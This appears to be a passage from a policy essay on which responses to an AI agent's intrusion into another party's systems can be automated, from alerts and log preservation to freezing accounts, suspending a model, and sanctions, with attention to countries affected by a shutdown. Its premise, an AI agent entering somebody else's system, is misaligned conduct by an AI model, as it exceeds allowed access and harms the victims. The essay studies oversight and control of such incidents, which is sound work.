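How easily people can undo a measure is a better guide to whether to automate it than how urgent it is. Alerts are the easiest case because a person can correct a mistaken one an hour later. When a company's monitoring shows that one of its AI agents has entered somebody else's system, software could send the victim and both governments a standard message with the time, the affected address and a contact. The company's lawyers would have to approve the wording in advance so that legal review doesn't delay the alert.

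Preserving evidence can also be automatic. The same alarm could stop the company's systems from deleting the agent's logs and stop the hosting firm's systems from overwriting its traffic records. A court or an authorised official should still decide who reads the preserved data, because the logs may contain customers' private conversations. A time limit would help keep temporary storage from becoming permanent surveillance. Under the Budapest Convention, for example, a country's order to preserve data can last at most 90 days, though the country may allow renewals.

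Freezing a single account falls in between. A company can unfreeze an account within minutes, and most accounts don't run anything vital. Software could freeze an ordinary account on suspicion if a person reviews the decision within an hour or two. The company should identify hospitals, power companies and other essential services in advance, and a person would decide whether to freeze their accounts.

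Suspending a whole model requires human judgement, because it means weighing the harm the model is doing against the harm its absence would do. Engineers can estimate whether a suspension would stop the incident, but a minister or regulator should decide how many cancelled operations are acceptable and answer for that choice. Advance planning can still speed up the decision by naming the official responsible, appointing a deputy for nights and holidays, and listing the services that would fail without the model. The plan can also set a threshold beyond which the official must decide within an hour, while leaving the choice to them.

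Sanctions and public accusations need the most deliberation, and delaying them does the least harm. The United States took 220 days to blame North Korea for WannaCry, long after the worm had stopped spreading. *The first 72 hours* recommends that when a foreign link seems plausible, governments exchange limited evidence through a technical channel prepared beforehand before they accuse anyone. An automatic penalty would skip that step and reward anyone who could make an attack look like a rival's.

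A suspension also affects countries that had no part in the decision. If Washington ordered an American company to switch off a model, clinics in Kenya and banks in Brazil could lose it within the same minute. Their governments would need at least a warning and a few hours to switch to an alternative, unless the danger left no time for either. The proposals focus much more on who may stop a model than on who represents the countries that depend on it.
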